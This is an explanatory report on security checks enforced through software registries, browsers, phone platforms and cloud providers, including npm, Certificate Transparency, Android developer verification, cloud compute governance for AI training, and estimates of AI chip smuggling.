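The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level, which required two people to review every change. Version 1.0 dropped the rules on source code to focus on builds. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, brought the source code rules back as a separate track (SLSA, 2025).

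The SLSA specification requires proof to travel with each piece of software, so that someone downstream can catch a package that bypassed the official release process. In theory, a company could instead rely on permissions that make this process the only path to release, but the specification warns that such permissions are almost impossible to set correctly and keep correct, and that people nearly always end up on the access lists.

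But provenance can block software only if someone downstream checks it. At Google, Borg Prime refuses a job that lacks the right provenance, but a developer who downloads a package from the internet can install it without checking its provenance. The specification suggests that a package registry could reject uploads that don't come from a project's official source code.

A more basic limit is that provenance records a package's origin but provides little evidence of whether the package is safe. In 2026, attackers released 84 malicious packages with valid provenance that named the correct project, and SLSA (2026) acknowledged that the provenance had not protected against the attack.

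### Package registries tighten their rules

Registries such as npm are a natural place for a check because one upload can reach a huge number of users. For years they mostly checked who was publishing, but a series of attacks has since led them to check much more.

In September 2025 a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm using maintainers' compromised accounts. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Two months earlier, npm had introduced trusted publishing, in which an approved build process proves its identity with a short-lived credential. This spares maintainers from storing an access token, a kind of password for programs, that a thief could use for months. GitHub had meant to let adoption grow on its own, but after the attack it announced plans to restrict the other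 ways of publishing. Google had also gone from volunteers to a mandate, but it could assign the work to its own employees, while GitHub has to get many outside maintainers to switch.

The hardest part has been npm's tokens that skip the second factor, an override that many of those maintainers had good reason to use. npm offered them because an automated release has no person present to supply the second factor. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), published that November, told maintainers with automated publishing to consider enabling the bypass or to use trusted publishing, so the registry was itself suggesting the override for routine work.

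GitHub is withdrawing the two-factor bypass for npm tokens in stages. Since the end of July 2026, tokens with the bypass can no longer create other tokens or change who maintains a package, and GitHub aims to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027, according to its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). After that, automated processes that use these tokens will only be able to stage a release for a maintainer to approve with two-factor login. Maintainers can choose to switch to this arrangement early, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

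Maintainers who adopt trusted publishing, the safer route, may still keep old tokens. Until September 2026, trusted publishing could release a new version but couldn't change the labels that mark which version is the latest. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) explains that maintainers who had otherwise given up tokens had to keep one for this task. In March 2026, attackers used a token route that remained open beside the checked one to publish malicious versions of the JavaScript package axios, SecurityWeek reported.

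npm has also begun to examine the packages themselves. Since July 2026 it has scanned each newly published package before anyone can install it, then released it, held it for manual review or blocked it. The delay is typically about five minutes, and publishers can appeal, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). GitHub gives no detection rate and promises only to block the malware it can detect.

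Some legitimate security tools look like malware to a scanner. GitHub asks their maintainers to declare what the tool does and why, instead of exempting it. The declaration doesn't guarantee publication and can trigger extra scanning. Maintainers can't remove the declaration in later versions, and they can't publish a package that has one directly with a token that bypasses two-factor authentication. This is a good way to design an exception, because a malicious publisher gains little by claiming it.

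The scan covers only code that passes through npm, but a package can also tell a user's computer to fetch code directly from a source repository or a web address. Version 12 of npm's installation program, also released in July, blocks both kinds of download unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). By default, it also stops packages from running their own scripts during installation. Users can switch the old behaviour back on, so the registry is still not compulsory, but a package can no longer bypass it without the user's knowledge.

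Trusted publishing has also needed repairs. A maintainer sets it up by naming the repository that may publish a package, and if that name later becomes free, someone else can claim it. More than 1,500 packages were open to hijacking this way, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in remembered approvals, and here the gap could last far longer than the fifty seconds in the Kubernetes example. GitHub now cancels any such setting that nobody has validated within 48 hours.

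## Checks enforced by browsers and phone platforms

A company can drop an inconvenient check it runs on itself much more easily than one enforced by a platform it needs to reach its users. Google has built two of these platform checks. The one in its Chrome browser has applied for years to the companies that vouch for websites' identities, and the one in Android phones has applied to app developers since September 2026.

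### How a website proves its identity

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that the server belongs to the bank. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority, or CA, issues the certificate after verifying who runs the site. Browsers keep a list of trusted CAs and accept only certificates they can trace back to one of them.

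The weakness is that any CA on the list can usually vouch for any website. A criminal who gets a certificate in the bank's name from one careless CA, and who can intercept the bank's traffic, can impersonate the bank. The visitor sees an ordinary secure connection, and the bank may never learn that the certificate exists. In 2011 a widely trusted CA wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran, according to Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*

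Google developed Certificate Transparency in response to several such cases, as *SoK* (2019) recounts. The idea is to make every certificate public, so that the bank can find the ones it never asked for. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The CA prepares a "precertificate" containing the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
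2. It submits the precertificate to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that commits the log to publishing the entry.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the website's operator.
5. The browser looks for enough timestamps from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it refuses the connection and shows an error page.

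The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Each log combines the hashes of its entries, pair by pair, until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that hash. An outsider who has kept an earlier version of the hash can therefore request proof that the current log still contains everything it did then.

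So the log is a recording check, and the browser makes it compulsory by blocking certificates without proof of recording. The browser only verifies some signatures, which it can do without contacting the logs. It doesn't judge whether the bank really asked for the certificate, which would be hard. In September 2018, verifying the signatures took Chrome 1.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 88 milliseconds for validating a certificate.

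### From optional to required

In September 2013 Google announced a rule, effective January 2015, for extended-validation certificates, which CAs issue after extra checks on the applicant. The penalty was mild. For certificates that broke the rule, Chrome stopped displaying the organisation's name beside the address but still connected without a warning. Google also listed existing certificates that were already in the logs and exempted them. Despite more than a year's notice, most CAs didn't start including timestamps until the month before the deadline.

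The next steps had harsher penalties. From June 2016, Chrome rejected new certificates from Symantec, a CA that had wrongly issued certificates before, unless Symantec had recorded them in Certificate Transparency logs. Google then extended the logging requirement to all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 30, 2018. In late July of that year, Chrome began blocking certificates that didn't comply.

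Logging was already common by then. In the week ending February 1, 2018, 63.2% of the encrypted connections that Chrome assessed met its logging policy, although Chrome would have penalised a failure on only about 15% of connections. Much of the rest came from companies that logged certificates voluntarily. Cloudflare, which runs servers for many websites, logged every certificate it served, and its certificates accounted for 42.4% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. But the coming rule also led GlobalSign, another CA, to start adding timestamps to all its certificates in autumn 2017, before the rule applied.

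By early September 2018 the requirement covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied.

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) measured network traffic at the University of California, Berkeley and found timestamps in only 32.6% of connections. The share stayed fairly constant even after April. This conflicts with Chrome's figures less than it seems to, because the rule covered only new certificates, which websites obtain gradually as old ones expire, and Chrome blocked nothing under it until July. People on one campus may also visit a different mix of sites from Chrome's users worldwide.

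I find Stark and colleagues' comparison of Certificate Transparency with key pinning more informative than either percentage. Key pinning was another defence against rogue certificates, in which a website told browsers which keys to accept for it. Every site owner had to set it up, and mistakes were easy to make. Very few adopted it, and Chrome decided to drop it. Certificate Transparency put the work on a small number of CAs instead, so most site owners were covered without doing anything or even knowing about it.

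Evidence on wrongly issued certificates is thinner. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the logs have revealed problems at many CAs, including many problems the CAs didn't know about, but it gives no count. Gasser, Hof and colleagues (2018), in *In log we trust*, found nearly 900,000 certificates that broke the industry's formatting rules, mainly because of a few CAs. Formatting errors usually reflect sloppiness rather than an attack, so this figure is better evidence that outsiders can now inspect CAs' work than that they have caught many impostors.

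Nearly every CA now includes timestamps automatically, but CAs still have to switch to new logs twice a year. Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, reported in December that 16 CAs had mishandled the latest changes within a week and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. When browsers enforce a blocking check, a CA's clerical error can make a customer's website unreachable.

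### What gets past the log

Certificate Transparency reveals a bad certificate but doesn't prevent one. If an attacker tricks a CA into issuing a certificate, the CA can log it as usual and Chrome will accept it. Protection starts only when someone notices the log entry. The site's owner can then ask the CA to revoke the certificate, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that misbehaves. A large company can watch the logs or pay a monitoring service, but many small organisations presumably do neither. Of the three rates used earlier, coverage is now very high, but detection still depends on who is watching the logs.

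A log could also issue a timestamp and then fail to publish the certificate. Chrome's 2018 policy therefore required between two and five timestamps, with at least one from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else, so an attacker would have had to corrupt at least two operators to hide a certificate. Outsiders also check the logs. In February 2017, a log run by the company Venafi presented two inconsistent versions of itself after an outage. An external researcher's software detected the inconsistency, and Chrome then disqualified the log.

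The phased start meant that a rogue CA could avoid the new rule by backdating a certificate, as Böck (2018) pointed out in *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory*. Chromium's later description of the requirement includes no cut-off date, so this gap has probably closed.

Chrome permanently exempts certificates issued by private CAs from its logging requirement. A company can create its own CA and install it on its own computers. The exemption seems reasonable, because these certificates work only on machines where someone has deliberately installed that CA. The exemption also lets companies keep the names of internal websites secret. Google refused to let CAs hide names in the public logs, arguing that attackers would use the same option.

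Administrators can also turn the check off for chosen sites or CAs on computers they manage. When Chrome began blocking in 2018, the US government told federal agencies to do this for internal websites whose certificates would otherwise fail. Its notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, instructed agencies to list only specific subdomains, but copying its sample settings in full would have turned off the check for every .gov and .mil site. Overrides often grow in this way because a broad exemption takes less work than a precise one.

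Ordinary users can also override the check, and often do. In the week ending July 2, 2018, users clicked through 47.8% of Chrome's Certificate Transparency warnings, compared with 28% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass and 4.9% of its warnings about phishing or malware. The Certificate Transparency warnings on the worst-affected sites usually resulted from a CA's mistake or lack of support for the system, so most users who clicked through them probably reached the genuine website. However, an attack with an unlogged certificate would produce the same warning.

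Some users opened the site in another browser. Stark and colleagues read 75 threads in Chrome's help forum, many of them prompted by a bug that had caused false warnings, and in 19% of the threads users noted that the affected sites worked elsewhere. A visitor can easily avoid a browser's check by switching browsers, but a CA can't rely on this because it can't expect all its customers' visitors to give up Chrome.

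### Android developer verification

Android has long allowed "sideloading", or installing apps from outside an official app store. Google's new rule requires developers to identify themselves to Google and register their apps. Otherwise, users can't install the apps through the normal process on certified Android devices, which ship with Google's services. These devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by the open-source app store F-Droid (cited in The Hacker News, 2026).

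Verification normally requires government identification and a $25 fee, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Developers must also show that they hold their app-signing key. Google has been adding a service to most Android devices that checks whether an app is registered. The requirement is meant to stop people who distribute harmful apps from staying anonymous and returning under a new name. Registration identifies the developer but doesn't establish that the app is safe.

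The rule has started more narrowly than Google first planned. Google (2025) said that from September 2026 the rule would cover any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google (2026) then limited the first stage in those countries to apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. This stage took effect on September 30. According to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will reach all other installation sources over several months.

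As of early December 2026, the rule doesn't yet cover apps that people download from a website or an independent store. It should matter most for those apps, since most developers on Google Play had already verified their identities.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs. This is good evidence that the rule will inconvenience few users, but weak evidence about how many harmful apps it will stop. In June, Google said registration covered nearly all installs on Google Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. Developers of harmful apps are probably overrepresented in the remaining 1%. Others may register with a stolen or borrowed identity, in which case the check would cover them without detecting them.

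### The exceptions, and the critics

Google has made some exceptions. Developers and technically skilled users can still install unregistered apps through Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer. Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without a fee or government identification. Google has raised the number of devices they can share apps with from 20 to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

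The third exception, which Google calls the "advanced flow", is open to any user. The user turns on a developer setting, unlocks the phone again to prove who they are, and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone and wait 24 hours before they can allow unverified apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

Google added the delay because scammers pressure victims into installing malicious apps. A day's wait gives the victim time to calm down or ask someone, while a person who wants an unregistered app loses only one day. This is a clever way to design an override because it hinders scammers more than legitimate users. The "indefinitely" option weakens this protection, though, because someone who chose it a year ago to install one harmless app would have no waiting period when a scammer calls.

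Many Android enthusiasts dislike the new sideloading rules. In a poll by the news site Android Authority, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it makes Android less open (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The respondents were self-selected readers of the site, who probably care about sideloading much more than most phone owners do.

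Given the exceptions, the campaign Keep Android Open goes too far when it argues that from 2027 nobody will be able to develop Android apps without registering with Google, and that owners will irrevocably lose the right to run the software they choose. But a narrower complaint seems right to me. A developer who wants to reach the general public without asking each user to wait a day first will need Google's approval and have to accept its terms, even if the developer has never used Google's store. Some developers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a limited account that reaches 50 devices won't help them much.

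### Why the overseen companies comply

Neither check needed a new law or the consent of the companies it covers. Chrome had over two billion installs by 2018, so a certificate authority whose certificates Chrome rejects would have few buyers. An app that most phones won't install in the normal way loses most of its potential users. Google could also impose a harsher penalty in its own store. Forsythe (2026) warned developers in *Android developer verification* that apps still unregistered after September 30 risked removal from the store worldwide.

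Compliance also takes little effort. Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes, and it registered 99% of the apps on Google Play automatically. With CAs, too, a few large organisations did the work for everyone else. Independent developers outside Google Play have to register their apps themselves, so the last stage of the Android rollout may go less smoothly than the first.

Chrome limited the effect of mistakes by enforcing its Certificate Transparency rule in stages. When enforcement began for Symantec's certificates in 2016, several popular websites stopped working properly because they had accidentally chosen an option that hid their full domain names from the logs. Certificate Transparency problems made up 1.2% of Chrome's certificate errors in early September and 0.3% five weeks later, after most of the sites had fixed them. A similar mistake across all CAs at once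 could have led many more people to ignore the warnings or leave Chrome. The staged approach also meant that nearly five years passed between Google's first announcement and general enforcement.

The two systems differ most in who can inspect the results. Anyone can read the certificate logs, and outsiders have used them to catch mistakes by CAs and by the logs' own operators. Android developers prove their identities only to Google. Other people can look up whether an app's name is registered, but they have to trust that Google verified the right person.

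## Cloud providers as gatekeepers of computing power

Browser and phone makers can impose checks on other companies because those companies need them to reach users. An AI developer that rents its computers depends on its cloud provider before it even has a model to offer. Several researchers have therefore proposed that cloud providers check who rents very large amounts of compute and, as far as possible, what for. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and must sometimes refuse to board them, and banks keep records on customers and try to stop illicit payments.

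### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives two reasons for overseeing AI through compute. The most capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute. Compute is also easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

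Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it needs an industrial building and a big electricity supply. Satellite images show most such buildings but not what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centres contain mainly ordinary servers. Only someone with access to the machines can find out whether a training run is under way.

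Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can cut off anyone else who uses it, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm after publication. Excludability would make a cloud provider a gatekeeper for developers who rent its chips. But when a developer owns its chips, only the developer, the party under oversight, can refuse access.

Inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. The total depends on the number format, since many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A bigger problem is that the total measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and that inexpensive improvements after training could change what a model can do.

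The supply chain for computing power is more concentrated in chip design and manufacturing than in cloud services. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactured the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China, but smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda also rent out AI chips. A customer that one provider turns away can try another, so renting is a chokepoint only if every provider with a large enough cluster applies the check, including providers in other countries.

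### One large rental, step by step

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. These roles could apply, for example, when a company wants to rent 30,000 AI chips for 97 days to train a model in a country where developers must notify the government of very large training runs.

The provider first checks who the company is, who ultimately owns it, and whether either is on a list of barred customers. A law that requires this is called a know-your-customer rule, an idea borrowed from banking. A name and a credit card aren't enough, because a well-funded customer with something to hide can set up a front company. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the deeper checks that banks run on risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. These checks would be far too expensive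 to run on every cloud customer, but providers could run them on the very few who rent as many as 30,000 chips.

The provider also asks what the company plans to run. For a very large training run, the provider requires proof that the company has notified the government, and doesn't give it access to the machines without that proof. Here the provider acts as an enforcer, and the check is a blocking check.

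During the rental, the provider acts as a securer by guarding the building, updating the hardware's built-in software and keeping other customers away from the company's data. Heim and colleagues think that good practice by both provider and customer would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not government-backed hackers.

The provider also keeps records of how the company uses the machines and checks those records against what the company declared. For example, the company may have said it would train many small models, but all 30,000 chips have been working on a single job for weeks. The provider can ask for an explanation, then report the company, reduce its access or end its access entirely. If the finished model later causes harm, the records can help investigators find out who trained it.

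Providers can easily cut off a customer, and already do, but they currently can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Their unwillingness to act may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour (one chip for one hour), a rental of 70 million chip-hours would bring in about $140 million, which gives the provider a strong reason to accept an unconvincing explanation from the customer. Providers that face no penalty for letting bad customers through probably won't screen them very strictly.

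### What the billing records reveal

Most of the records that this scheme needs already exist, because providers have to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They found roughly the following:

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
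| Type and number of chips, network layout, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers normally can't see it |

The records that are hardest to fake are also the least detailed. They show that a customer had enough chips, with fast enough connections between them, for long enough to train a large model, but not that the customer trained one.

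Power and network records can help distinguish a large training run from a service that answers users' questions. During a large training run, thousands of chips typically work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. A service has to exchange data with its users, and its load usually rises and falls with demand.

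Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to fool them.

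Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 20 of whom are secretly training very large models, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of each group. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 innocent customers, so more than two-thirds of its reports to the regulator would be false. Checking only customers with tens of thousands of connected chips would help a lot, since there are few of them and a much larger share are probably training big models. A provider could also investigate each flagged customer before reporting them.

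None of these records show what a model is learning, whether its training data included dangerous biology, or whether the developer ran safety tests. A provider could find out by reading the customer's code and data, but cloud companies avoid doing this and would lose many customers if they started. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a sealed part of the hardware confirm specific facts about a job, such as which tests it included, without showing the provider anything else.

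### From chip-hours to FLOP

Laws usually set compute thresholds in FLOP, while cloud bills count chip-hours. The conversion is simple:

**chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × 3,600 × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, about that of an H100, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour at an assumed 40% utilisation. At that rate, a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 69 million. The company with 30,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under ten days and 10²⁶ on day 97.

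The provider knows the chip-hours almost exactly but has to estimate utilisation. The same rental would have produced about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. So a provider often can't tell from the bill alone whether a customer near a threshold has crossed it.

A cloud provider can, however, calculate the most computation a customer could have done. At 100% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours, so a customer who computed with 16-bit numbers and used fewer chip-hours can't have reached 10²⁶ FLOP at that provider. Heim and colleagues point out that this works even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was running.

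### Splitting the job

The words "at that provider" leave a gap, because the company can split a training run across several providers. Suppose it rents 30,000 chips from one provider for 32 days, saves the partly trained model, and continues training at a second provider and then a third, for 32 days each. Each provider bills about 23 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the total. Even at full utilisation, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours, more than any one provider bills. All three providers can therefore keep perfect records and correctly conclude that nobody trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model on their machines.

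A cautious provider could calculate its ceiling from the chip's faster 8-bit speed, which would halve the ceiling to 14 million chip-hours. The provider would then flag the company, along with many smaller customers, but the company could respond by splitting its work among six providers.

Moving from one provider to the next in this way takes some time and effort, but it doesn't need a fast connection between data centres. Training in several data centres at once is harder, though new methods are making it more practical.

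Developers could stay below a compute threshold by splitting a job across several cloud clusters, much as bank customers break up large transactions to stay below the reporting limit. One response is to lower the threshold. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that several members of an expert working group thought thresholds might have to be ten times lower if a developer could split a job across about ten clusters. Providers might also have to look for accounts with similar payment details or activity at similar times. Tang and Tran warn that this would mostly affect lawful users, such as researchers and start-ups, who would face more logging and identity checks. Other members thought that a sensible threshold would still not affect routine cloud use, because it takes so much less compute than training a leading model.

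The better response is probably for every provider to report its largest customers' chip-hours to one regulator in the same format, so that the regulator can add them up and see all 69 million. Heim and colleagues recommend standard, combined reporting for this reason. But a developer could rent through three subsidiaries with different names, and the regulator would know to combine their totals only if the providers had found out who ultimately owns each one. Identity checks therefore matter even to a regulator that cares only about the size of training runs.

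### The law in December 2026

No law in the United States or the European Union yet creates the full scheme. The main compute thresholds apply to developers, and the newest US rule on cloud access is about where the customer comes from.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty falls on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ with mainly biological data | Developers, and cloud providers with foreign customers | Revoked in January 2025 |
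| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Developers | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 units of processing performance for customers from listed countries | Chip exporters and data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 |

President Biden's order of October 2023 came closest to making cloud providers gatekeepers. It called for them to identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models on a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example. A foreign company using 30,000 chips for 97 days would have done enough training to meet the first condition, but its cluster would have been too small for the provider to have to report it.

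The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for foreign cloud customers in early 2024, but it doesn't seem to have become a working requirement. In February 2026, Tang and Tran still described cloud services as lacking a dedicated system of controls, and reported that Chinese-linked customers were renting through intermediaries to hide their identities. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). As with other optional checks, the providers least inclined to look for misuse would be the least likely to report it.

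The Remote Access Security Act would go further by extending US export-control law to cloud services. The House of Representatives had passed it by February 2026, when Tang and Tran wrote that it was still before Congress. They thought it could give officials a clearer basis for restricting foreigners' use of chips in the United States, where the law is more complicated than for chips sent abroad.

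Export officials said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that position. BIS (2026) said the new rule should stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

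The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Although the rule regulates the supply of chips, in effect it requires data centre operators to know who their customers are.

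"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100-class chip scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than any the training thresholds would catch, and it applies whether or not the customer is training a model.

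According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several of them. But a customer who rents 500 chips from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below it, provided that none of those operators serves other customers from the listed countries.

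Under the EU and California thresholds, a developer's duties depend on the total compute used for its model, wherever the training took place. Splitting the job therefore hides evidence of the total but doesn't change the developer's obligations. The total is difficult to establish. Ansari observes that the EU law and the former US order both relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

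Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months, which means a tenfold increase in around 20 months. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a full vote of Parliament (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*), but someone still has to decide when to change it.

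### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and Amazon own the machines they use, so they never face a rental check. In 2024 most other major developers had close partnerships with a large cloud company. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced AI research takes place at these companies or in partnership with them. A rental check could therefore cover nearly every large rental and still miss many of the most important training runs.

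Partnerships between cloud companies and developers are an awkward middle case. The cloud company is legally separate and could refuse service. But if it has invested in the developer or sells the developer's models, it would lose much more than one customer's fees by refusing.

Heim and colleagues reply that the duties should apply to anyone who operates enough compute, including companies that use it only themselves. This closes the legal gap, since a technology company couldn't avoid the duties by calling its training "internal". But such a company can fill only two of the four roles credibly, securing its machines and keeping records of its own use. An outside party has to take over verification and enforcement, because a company that verifies its own work is self-reporting, and it is unlikely to cut off its own flagship project. An auditor would at least have records to inspect, because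 a company with tens of thousands of chips has to track which teams are using them. The auditor would also need some assurance that nobody had edited the records.

Executive Order 14110 instead required any company that acquired a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not the company rented out any of the machines. A regulator would then know where large training runs could happen, but not when they did. The regulator could compare the reports with electricity use, which power companies often measure independently. But Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

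Checks can also apply to the purchase of chips, which people who own their machines can't avoid. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose know-your-customer checks on chip buyers, a global register of chips, and tamper-proof hardware limits that would stop a training run at a set number of FLOP. The hardware limits would work the same way on rented and privately owned machines.

The hardware for this isn't ready. H100 chips already have counters that count their operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to falsify the count. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Until then, anyone overseeing a developer that owns its data centres must rely mainly on the developer's records and on whatever power the law gives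 outsiders to inspect them.

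## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

An export licence makes the sale of a chip a chokepoint, but only for the first buyer. The government checks that buyer once, before the chip ships, and the chip can then be used for years and moved elsewhere without going through the check again. A company in Malaysia might pass the check, take delivery and send the chips on to a data centre in Shenzhen, where they would run just as well.

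The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These rules are hard to enforce, partly because chip designers often sell through intermediaries, and each handover is a chance to divert the chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user.

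Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips did seem to be happening.

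### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. Many of these chips were faster than Nvidia's H100, so Epoch AI also gives the total as about 660,000 "H100-equivalents", which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

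Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. At the supply end, it collected indictments and press reports that describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for more than 80% of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China.

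Epoch AI then scaled up the known cases to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. This assumption accounts for much of the uncertainty in the estimate. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 125,000, while a rate of 10% would imply a million. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

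At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for chips that don't go through such sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the supply end. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so they aren't fully independent.

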